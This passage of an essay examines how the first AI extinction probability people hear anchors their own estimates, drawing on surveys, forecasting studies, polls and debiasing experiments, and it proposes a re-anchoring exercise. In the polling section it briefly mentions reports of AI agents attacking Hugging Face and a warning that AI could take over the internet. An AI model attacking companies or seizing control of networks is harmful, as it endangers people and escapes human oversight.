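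A LessWrong reader suggested repeating the poll with named people whose estimates are more extreme, such as Hinton or Musk, and with LeCun as a contrast. If respondents' estimates followed each person's number, the 5% probably mattered. If their estimates barely changed from one expert to another, it's more likely that people don't find expert opinion persuasive. This wouldn't separate the effect of the number from that of the person's reputation, but it would be more informative than another poll with a single number.

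### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have directly tested whether the first p(doom) newcomers hear still affects their estimates after they see a wider range of expert views. Such an experiment would randomly assign the first number, then show all participants the same range of views before asking for their estimates.

Several studies come close to testing whether newcomers anchor on the first AI doom probability they hear. The Forecasting Research Institute varied the format and the examples but gave people no expert's p(doom). AI Impacts gave some people an expert figure, but only after everyone had stated an estimate, and nobody saw a competing figure. The recession study used random numbers and wasn't about AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063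 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test compared themes, and someone can adopt the probability in a message without being moved by it.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

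n ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / gap)²

If newcomers' estimates vary as much as AI researchers' do, the standard deviation is 23 points. The price experiments suggest that, several weeks later, people who first heard 95% would give estimates about 11 points higher than people who first heard 5%. Detecting that gap would take about 70 people per group, not counting those who drop out. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 330 per group. These figures are rough because p(doom) estimates don't follow a bell curve and showing people a wider range might shrink the gap.

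The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so experimenters could avoid deception by truthfully giving one group the median and the other the mean. Both numbers would come from the same experts, so the source's reputation wouldn't differ between groups. But with anchors this close together, the slope of 0.24 from the price experiments suggests that the immediate gap between the groups' estimates might be only about 2.7 points. Detecting it would take about 1,150 people per group.

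### How firmly people hold their estimates

Differences between the tasks may mostly explain why the AI Impacts participants seem stubborn and the Forecasting Research Institute's seem easily swayed. Someone who types 10%, reads a short argument and sees the same question again can repeat the answer without any conviction. Someone who has said 2% and then has to complete "1 in X" needs to produce a new number, so an estimate that stays the same for a few minutes in one format may change in another.

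Many people may have a rough verbal judgement, such as "unlikely but possible", and turn it into whatever number looks low on the scale in front of them. This would explain why some participants chose the lowest probability on the list and why buttons for small ranges led to lower answers. It would also explain Khan's optimistic 15%. But it can't be true of everyone, because a mean of 24% in the AI Impacts polls implies that a sizeable minority gave high numbers. Some of them may have used a high number to mean they had no idea. A LessWrong reader with a background in the psychology of argumentation noted that people sometimes say "fifty-fifty" even when they know the proportions are 70 to 30.

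If this is right, scale distortion may explain more of the anchoring in p(doom) estimates than it did in estimates of lengths and recessions, because people have plenty of practice with metres and very little with probabilities of one in a million.

Karger advises allowing for more uncertainty when using such numbers, since they may depend as much on how researchers ask as on what people believe. Changes over time call for the same caution, because the public surveys took place before September 2026, when millions of people saw Hubinger's 10%. If many more people answered 10% in a new survey and stuck to it, some might only be remembering a number from the news.

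## Observations of people whose estimates met other views

Without that experiment, the closest evidence comes from people who gave an estimate, heard somebody disagree and answered again. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

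About 180 people came to the event, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous poll before and after it. Kestin and Soares report that these respondents' median estimate of the probability that "unimpeded" AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

The median's rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only stay the same or jump by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

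| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic changed their estimates the most. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, but the drop in their average comes from only two people.

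Even the least familiar group weren't quite newcomers. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the topic, and everybody had given an estimate before Soares began. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just learned a lot might decide that they had known little beforehand. That would make the least familiar group look more persuadable than it was.

### Where the 50% came from

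The people who knew least gave initial estimates about as high as everyone else's, roughly ten times the median AI researcher's 5%. One explanation is that worried people go to talks with titles like this one. Before the event, 93% of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

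The title may also have been an anchor. "Everyone dies" is a prediction of close to 100%, and most of the audience had presumably read it before they answered the first poll.

The answer options could have raised estimates too. Each range had a verbal label, and the one for 20–40% was "possible but unlikely". Someone who thought of the risk in those words and picked the matching label would count as 30%. Only one of the seven ranges was below 5%, so people at 4% and at one in a million had to give the same answer. The 40–60% range was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which would suit people who had no idea.

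### A number or an hour of arguments

Suppose the audience did move towards a number near 100%. If the people with little familiarity started at the audience's average of about 50%, they covered a quarter of the distance to 97.5%, the midpoint of the top range:

12 / (97.5 − 50) ≈ 0.25

This is almost the same as the immediate slope of 0.24 in the first price experiment, but the match is little evidence of anchoring, because good arguments could have moved people just as far. Anchoring on one high number should also have moved people more if they started lower, since they had further to go. Kestin and Soares found that starting estimates did not significantly predict who changed their answer. This counts slightly against anchoring, though the test is weak with 89 people and such wide ranges.

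There was no comparison group, so the effect of the number can't be separated from that of the arguments. Separating them would take at least one more audience that heard the same case without the title or any probability. There was also no follow-up, so the 12 points could have shrunk within a week, as the effect of random prices did.

Other features of the event probably raised the result. The speaker and the moderator ran the survey, and they acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after the talk. Of the 129 people who answered the first poll, 40 did not answer the second. If people unimpressed by the talk were more likely to skip the second poll, the average among those who answered it would overstate the effect.

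Kestin and Soares think the gain in confidence suggests that people were really updating their beliefs. But an hour of hearing reasons that fit a high number could produce the same gain through selective accessibility. As in Blankenship and colleagues' experiments, that much thinking could also make an attendee's new estimate harder to change later, whether or not it is right.

### Forecasters who barely moved

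People who have thought their forecasts through are much harder to shift. Karger and colleagues report that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

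The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. If each group had given the other's view as much weight as its own, the medians would have met at about 1.8%, halfway between 25% and 0.10% in log-odds. On that scale, the concerned group's median moved about 10% of the way there and the sceptics' about 6%.

Even this small convergence wasn't all due to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

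It is tempting to conclude that both groups had anchored on their own first estimates. But people can respond sensibly to evidence and still disagree as much as before. According to Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds a person gives to a claim like this:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster at 25% both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a catastrophe. The sceptic should move to about 0.3%, and the concerned forecaster to 50%. The gap between them doubles in percentage points but stays the same in log-odds, because they treated the evidence identically.

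The groups started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived.

The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. An argument that leads one person to triple their estimate may hardly change the estimate of someone who distrusts that kind of reasoning. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks the other group's methods are poor has little reason to move towards its median estimate.

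Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The participants also weren't pessimistic or optimistic about everything. When the institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute seems to be about how soon AI becomes dangerous and whether it would kill nearly everyone, which is hard to explain as attachment to a particular estimate.

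Participants could also name evidence that would change their minds. At least half of each group had a question, usually one that would be answered by 2030, that was about as informative as the one in this invented example. A sceptic whose estimate is 1% thinks an event is 20% likely, and would move to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. But few of these questions would bring the groups' estimates much closer. One of the best was about what the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, would find about AI systems' ability to operate on their own. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

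Karger and colleagues offer a less charitable explanation for the lack of movement in the tournament. They think it would be puzzling if the participants were methodical Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. However, someone who sincerely believes the danger is decades away would forecast the same way.

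Looking for confirmation resembles selective accessibility, except that someone looking for confirmation is defending a view they already hold, not testing a number they were given. To show that a first number caused the disagreement, researchers would need to know which number each forecaster heard first, and ideally would have assigned it at random. These participants had already formed their views before the study, and the institute selected the 22 because they disagreed.

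Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. A newcomer who hears a high p(doom) from one of these proponents and then asks what other people think could get a second number that is too high.

### Whether a track record helps

A newcomer might hope to avoid the problem by trusting whichever group forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers.

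The superforecasters and the specialists both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%.

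This is a reason to take the superforecasters' 0.38% less seriously, because people who expect slow progress will tend to expect less danger this century. It isn't decisive, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and participants who did well were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. If that also holds for forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check, a newcomer would do better to look for the median of many forecasts than for one person to trust.

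### People who say they borrowed a number

One writer with a background in mathematics and computer science used to see AI safety as a suitable career. The writer later blamed the belief in AI risk on three mistakes: misleading language, a wish for cosmic significance and anchoring on unjustified probabilities.

The writer argues that people describe the size of the future in powers of ten but risks in percentages. A probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd as a percentage, so people settle on a much larger one. The anchoring in this account therefore has little to do with hearing another person's p(doom). The explanation fits the survey in which the public's median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million with a different format and a list of rare events.

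Using exponents instead of percentages may create its own problem, because it makes absurdly small probabilities easy to write. The writer suggests that the chance of AI safety work being effective could be below 10⁻⁵⁰, and defends the figure only with a rough draft. Readers also can't tell from the account how much each of the three mistakes mattered, and people who have changed their minds have a motive to see their old belief as a bias.

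An employee of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, commenting in a personal capacity, described a more deliberate way of borrowing other people's estimates, which the commenter called deferring "at a discount". The commenter finds the arguments of knowledgeable people with high estimates fairly persuasive and arrives at a somewhat lower probability than theirs. The commenter then lowers it again, to around 5%, to allow for the social pressures and selection effects that may have inflated those people's estimates.

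Such a discount looks like adjusting from an anchor to an observer, but it may also be good reasoning. That depends on whether the discount is the right size, which is very hard for the person making it to judge. A useful check is to ask whether the same person would have raised their estimate to 5% if the first knowledgeable people they met had said 0.1%.

The commenter also noticed that discounting gives worried people a reason to exaggerate. If listeners cut every estimate to a quarter, an expert who wants them to believe 20% has to say 80%. Another reader accepted that the incentive could exist but didn't see anyone acting on it. That reader suspected that people often say 5% to mean "can't rule it out", since hardly anyone says 0.1% or 0.001%.

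In the same discussion, a critic observed that people often become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, and attributed this to social pressure. A defender replied that the pressure to dismiss the idea is stronger everywhere else, and that people need time and company to take such a strange risk seriously. Both could be right. Someone who moves there hears higher estimates, but also hears more arguments and makes new friends, and was probably already more interested in AI than most people.

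Newcomers' reactions to the September 2026 warnings also varied. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, Oliver (2026) mentions serious people who put the chance of destruction at 10%, and some who put it as high as one in four. Oliver claims no expertise and sees no choice but to believe them. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), who heard the same 10% estimate, is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill one another.

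Neither account shows how much the 10% influenced its author's estimate, since people can follow a number without noticing, as the Tucson estate agents may have done. Accounts of being anchored also come only from people who noticed it, or think they did.

### Polls before and after September 2026

Repeated polls could show whether the September warnings changed public opinion and whether the effect lasted. The most useful series is YouGov's, which asks Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by the end of 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs), then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

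Concern may have faded after the publicity of early 2023 and then returned, but the changes are small. The later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so chance could plausibly explain a difference of up to nearly 6 points between two of them. The April 2023 poll also asked two other questions first, which could have affected the answers.

The jump was clearer in Britain in 2023, when YouGov (2023) reported a 10-point increase in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. The best-known warning of that year, a statement from the Center for AI Safety, compared the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war and gave no probability. ChatGPT had also made AI famous by then. Whichever caused the rise, public concern can grow quickly without a number for people to anchor on.

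YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the best comparison for 2026. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. These figures are three years apart, so they don't show how much of the rise followed Hubinger's post. But if hearing a number had been the main cause, conservatives should have become more concerned too, unless they were less likely to hear it or trusted its source less.

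Other polls from that month suggest that worry was growing, but they did not measure the change on this question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings.

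The most dramatic figures came from questions with no earlier results for comparison. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

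Quinnipiac's 73% can't be compared directly with YouGov's much lower 43% from June 2025, because it is easier to agree that AI could potentially threaten survival, as Quinnipiac asked, than to worry that it will end the human race, as YouGov asked. YouGov's figure of 41% from early 2026 isn't a clean baseline either, because that question asked about "a technology" instead of AI. Roser (2026) makes a similar point about general attitudes to AI in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it.

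Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the earlier poll. So the warnings don't seem to have made people more negative about AI in general, though someone could easily become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to harm them in daily life.

As of early December 2026, no pollster appears to have published answers to the same extinction question from just before 8 September, just after it, and a month or two later. Without all three, nobody can tell whether concern rose and then fell. Even a clear rise and fall would be hard to attribute to the 10% figure, because reports of AI agents attacking the company Hugging Face came out in the same weeks, as did an essay in which Amodei warned, as Franzen notes, that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within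 6 to 12 months.

None of these polls asked for a probability, either. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration remarked that their group considered a 1% risk high. Someone who thinks this way could tell a pollster they are very concerned while holding a p(doom) far below the one in the headlines.

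## Trials of exercises that weaken an anchor

Newcomers can try to weaken the influence of the first p(doom) they hear before settling on their own estimate. Knowing about anchoring probably isn't enough. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler and Strack (2000) cite an experiment in which anchoring was just as strong after researchers warned people about it and told them which way it would push their estimates. Mussweiler and Strack instead tested consider-the-opposite, an exercise in which people list reasons the anchor may be wrong before they estimate.

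### Listing reasons against the number

The participants were 60 car mechanics and dealers, most with more than ten years' experience. An experimenter visited each one at work with a dented ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether it was worth fixing. He told some participants that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told the others 5,000. Everyone said whether this price was too high or too low. Half of the participants were also told that a friend of the experimenter disagreed with the price, and they gave reasons against it. Then all the participants estimated the car's value.

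The average estimates after the high and low prices differed by 1,043 marks without the reasons and 347 marks with them, so the anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.16. With only 15 people per group, the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The friend's disagreement may also have influenced the experts as a second opinion, regardless of the reasons they gave. Another possible explanation is that the question made mechanics feel free to contradict a customer. Mussweiler and Strack think this is unlikely because the exercise also worked for the low price, and telling customers their car is worth more wouldn't offend them.

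Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, ran a simpler version online with 1,221 public employees in the United Kingdom. Participants set a deadline for answering emails from the public and rated an employee's performance, each time after seeing a high or a low number. Before answering, some gave two reasons why the number was inappropriate.

| What people estimated | Gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups | Gap after listing reasons | Reduction |
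|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a car | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
| Deadline for answering emails | 20.0 days | 13.8 days | 31% |
| Performance rating out of 100 | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |

The exercise removed between a third and two thirds of the anchoring effect. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons because an earlier study of hindsight bias had found that listing two helped but listing ten did not. People who struggle to think of more reasons may decide the number was right. The car experts found it harder to argue against the low price, which was closer to what they thought the car was worth. They gave an average of 1.3 reasons against it and 2.7 against the high price. A newcomer who has heard 95% will probably find the exercise easier than one who has heard 10%.

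Chapman and Johnson had already tested a similar exercise on a probability estimate. As Mussweiler and Strack describe it, people compared the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number, then estimated that chance. Listing one reason that contradicted the anchor eliminated its effect.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker anchoring, or none, in experiments that included a debiasing exercise. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also found that debiasing reduced anchoring, but its overall results count against selective accessibility, the theory that led Mussweiler and Strack to their exercise. The exercise may therefore work for a different reason than the one they had in mind.

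Mussweiler and Strack's second experiment points to a risk. They asked 31 students whether the chance of Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next German election was above or below an anchor of 20% or 80%, and asked a similar question about the opposition leader. Before giving estimates, some students listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and others listed none.

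Listing arguments did not significantly change the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates, but it moved estimates in the direction argued. Students who argued that the event would happen gave estimates 0.97 standard deviations higher than those who argued that it wouldn't, compared with a gap of 0.65 between the two anchors. So listing reasons can change people's estimates whether or not they need correcting. A newcomer who hears 10% and isn't influenced by it might still lower their p(doom) after spending five minutes on reasons for optimism. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that the exercise can distort an accurate judgement.

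### Training with a follow-up after twelve weeks

Neither team checked whether the benefit of listing reasons lasted. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) did retest people later, but after a longer kind of training. Participants in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. Both explained anchoring and two other biases and taught remedies, such as considering alternative anchors. The game also gave players feedback on their mistakes. Of the 238 people who completed the session, 192 took another test online twelve weeks later.

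Anchoring fell by 0.70 standard deviations immediately after the game and was still 0.63 below its starting level twelve weeks later. For the video, the figures were 0.80 and 0.66. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with the tests. The people who dropped out may also have learned less than those who stayed.

People who had the training stayed better at resisting new anchors. The later test used different questions, so it couldn't show whether training had undone the influence of a number people already had in mind. A newcomer who watched the video in August 2026 might have been better at resisting Hubinger's 10% in September, but the experiment doesn't show whether watching it in October, after hearing that number, would have helped.

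Other trials of training also had some success. *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation Through a Digital Game* reports that a game and a slideshow were both effective. In another experiment, software developers estimated their own projects' productivity after seeing a high or low figure. The anchoring effect was 0.72 standard deviations among developers who had attended a workshop on biases, compared with 1.19 among those who had not, and most of the reduction was among those who saw the high figure. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite Adame (2016), in which consider-the-opposite worked online as part of training. Their own results suggest that it can also work online without the training.

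### Averaging two estimates of one's own

Someone who already has an estimate can make a second one and average the two. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, explain why this might help with an example in which the true value is 100. Guesses of 110 and 80 are off by 10 and 20, but their average, 95, is off by only 5 because one guess is too high and the other too low. If the second guess had been 120, the average would have been 115, which is worse than the first guess alone.

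Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, twice. About half simply made a second estimate. The others first had to assume that their original answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and decide whether those reasons meant it was too early or too late.

Averaging the two answers improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points in the first group and 4.1 in the second. Averaging a student's answer with another student's would have improved it by 7.1. Of the 50 students who did the exercise, 12 became less accurate.

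White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no advantage for the special instructions. Students who didn't get the instructions had repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students who did. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement across the 40 questions, and the many repeated answers pulled that median towards zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging. Both groups improved by about 5 years, from a typical error of about 131 years, and the effect sizes were almost identical (0.38 and 0.39).

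Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage depends on the measure, but defended their own measure because the instructions were meant to get people to change their answers. Both teams agree that averaging helps, and the gain is small on either measure. Waiting longer between the two guesses may also help. Herzog and Hertwig cite Vul and Pashler's finding that averaging then improves accuracy more, perhaps because the first guess has less influence on the second.

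This method may not do much for a newcomer with a strong anchor. Even with the special instructions, the students' two answers fell on opposite sides of the true date only 14% of the time. If hearing 95% has made a newcomer's first estimate much too high, their second will probably be too high as well. Imagining how someone else would answer could help. Herzog and Hertwig had people forecast the 2007 Swiss election twice, once from their own perspective and once from that of a person unlike them, and found gains similar to those from the special instructions.

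### Imagining the opposite extreme

In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous recommends thinking of a second number that is as extreme as the anchor but in the opposite direction. A buyer who sees a grossly overpriced house might imagine how much it would seem worth if the asking price had been surprisingly low. Plous gives no experiment that tested this advice.

There is some indirect evidence that considering a second, opposing number weakens an anchor. The German law students who read two opposing sentencing demands gave sentences that averaged close to the midpoint, though the second number didn't bring each student to a balanced view. Those demands came from lawyers in the case, and a number made up for an exercise may have less influence. Morewedge and colleagues trained people to consider alternative anchors, but they taught several other remedies too, so the results don't show how much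 this one contributed.

The meaning of "equally extreme" is also unclear for p(doom). If 50% is the middle, the opposite of 95% is 5%. If the middle is the median AI researcher's 5%, the opposite of 95% in log-odds is about 1 in 7,000, and the opposite of 10% is 2.4%. People have to choose a middle before they can find the opposite, but the middle is roughly what they are trying to estimate.

An easier exercise is to estimate twice, once from a number that seems too low and once from a number that seems too high. Herzog and Hertwig cite a study by Soll and Klayman in which people gave ranges for facts such as the year of Oscar Wilde's birth. Some gave a year they were 90% sure he was born after, then a year they were 90% sure he was born before. Their ranges were better calibrated, and more closely centred on the truth, than those of people who gave the whole range in one step.

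### A re-anchoring exercise

The following exercise combines these methods. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but evidence supports some of the steps. Suppose a newcomer read Hubinger's post in September 2026 and has been saying 10% ever since.

1. Write down the first number and its source. The newcomer writes "over 10% within ten years, from one researcher's post". The trials don't show that this weakens an anchor, but people can easily overlook where their estimates come from, as the Tucson estate agents may have done.
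2. Fix the outcome and the date. The newcomer chooses "AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100", and notices that Hubinger was answering a different question, about the next ten years. This step isn't a remedy for anchoring. It makes sure that all the later estimates are about the same event.
3. List two reasons why the number may be too high and two why it may be too low. It may be too high because killing every last person is very hard, and because governments might step in after a smaller disaster. It may be too low because Hubinger said "over" 10%, and because 2100 allows another 64 years for something to go wrong. The trials support listing reasons against an anchor, but not specifically listing reasons on both sides.
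4. Estimate again from a low start and from a high start, preferably on different days. The newcomer starts at 0.4% and moves up until the number no longer seems clearly too low, which happens at 2%. A few days later they start at 95% and move down until it no longer seems clearly too high, which happens at 20%. Soll and Klayman's study gives indirect support for making the two estimates separately, and Vul and Pashler's for the delay.
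5. Compare the two estimates and average them. The trials on historical dates suggest that averaging brings a small gain in accuracy.
6. Record the range, the average, the outcome and the date. No trial shows how long the result will last, so a written record gives the newcomer something to compare with when they repeat the exercise.

The comparison in step 5 gives the newcomer a rough measure of how much the starting point affects them:

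(20 − 2) / (95 − 0.4) ≈ 0.19

This works like an anchoring index for one person. It probably understates the effect, because people who remember their first answer may try to stay consistent with it.

For the average, 2% is odds of 1 to 49 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In log-odds:

(−3.89 − 1.39) / 2 = −2.64

This corresponds to odds of 1 to 14, or about 7%. The newcomer therefore records "2% to 20%, average 7%". A plain average of the percentages would have been 11%, so the choice of average determines whether the answer is below or above the original 10%. The range is more informative than either average.

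Starting low helps counter a habit that titotal describes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Somebody who knows little about supervolcanoes might give a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Knowing little about an event is a poor reason to give it at least a 5% chance.

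Listing reasons on both sides in step 3 is a compromise, because in the trials that reduced anchoring, people argued only against the anchor. If a newcomer's reasons are equally good on both sides, they may cancel out and leave the anchor's influence intact. But someone who has heard 10% doesn't know which way to correct, and listing reasons on only one side would push their estimate in that direction. Arguing only against the anchor makes more sense for someone who has heard 99%.

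A trial of the whole exercise would need more people than a trial that only measured anchoring. Suppose that after several weeks the average estimates of newcomers who first heard 95% and those who first heard 5% differ by 11 points, as the price experiments suggest, and the exercise halves that gap. Researchers would need four groups, because half the people who heard each number would do the exercise and half would not. With a standard deviation of 23 points, they would need about 550 people per group, or 2,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

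### Replacing one anchor with another

One objection is that the low and high starts are anchors too, as is an expert median or a list of familiar risks for comparison. titotal attributes the huge drop in estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's "1 in X" survey mostly to anchoring, and points out that at least one of the two medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude.

The estimates behind an expert median may be less independent than they look. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who puts a new risk at 5% in a report. Other thinkers read it and give similar numbers, then everyone else defers to them, and 5% becomes the moderate position. If the first estimate had been 0.1%, that might have become the norm instead.

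Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a similar point about the 2022 forecasting tournament. Its organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, because the outcomes were too far off to wait for. Now that the median forecasts are public, forecasters in a future tournament could score well by starting from them and adjusting slightly. The forecasts might then converge without any new evidence about AI.

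People can't avoid starting points, but estimating from two opposite ones at least shows them how much the starting point matters. An expert median is also evidence, unlike a number from a wheel. In the Basel experiment, another student's answer improved accuracy more than a student's own second attempt. So it makes sense for the newcomer to look up expert medians, but only after step 4, so that their own two estimates don't simply copy the medians. If they change their estimate, they can record both versions and the reason for the change.

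### Whether there is a right answer to move towards

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that nobody has a sound basis for estimating this risk. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents involving similar drivers, but no past event closely resembles extinction from AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published figures are guesses, even when experts have thought hard about them.

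A forecaster's track record wouldn't solve the problem, because someone could have an excellent record on everyday questions and still be wildly wrong about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better overall.

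If they are right, the exercise may only replace one guess with another. But the order in which people hear estimates can still affect their own, and researchers don't need to know the true risk to test whether an exercise reduces that effect. This is a modest goal, because an exercise could achieve it by moving everyone's estimates toward the same wrong number.

The objection also doesn't imply that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of this, since unreliable forecasts could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about what governments may impose on people, and they don't object to forecasts that help companies and other private decision makers. The lesson for a newcomer may be to record a very wide range,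 or to decide that they don't need a p(doom).

### Building an estimate from parts

Another way to escape a borrowed number is to split the question into steps, estimate each one and multiply. Small errors can then have large effects. titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages:

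0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

With a 70% chance at each stage, the answer would have been about 12%. The stages were also related, since a candidate who does well in one is more likely to do well in the next.

Estimates from such methods can vary widely. In 2025 one writer gave probabilities to 11 claims that would each undermine the case for AI doom, and calculated a p(doom) of 37.5%. The writer thought this was far too high, adjusted it for several reasons to be sceptical, including superforecasters' low estimates, and arrived at 3.38%.

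A year later the 11 claims gave 42.22%. This time the writer decided that most of the earlier adjustments had been mistakes, and gave 60% of the weight to the median superforecaster's 0.88%:

0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42%

The final estimate was five times the previous year's, although the result from the 11 claims had risen by less than five percentage points. The writer acknowledges that the 60% weight on the superforecasters is largely arbitrary and that averaging on a logarithmic scale would also have been reasonable. Averaging in log-odds with the same weights would have given about 5%. Averaging percentages, but with an 80% weight on the superforecasters, would have given about 9%.

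Splitting the question up can still be useful, because it shows which claims a person's estimate depends on. Readers could see why this writer's number had changed, which they can't do with most published estimates of p(doom). But the writer initially felt that 37.5% was too high, which suggests they already had a rough idea of a reasonable answer. Someone who keeps adjusting until the result feels right may end up back near their anchor. For the re-anchoring exercise, a number built from parts is better treated as one more estimate to compare with the others.

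### Exercises meant to calm people

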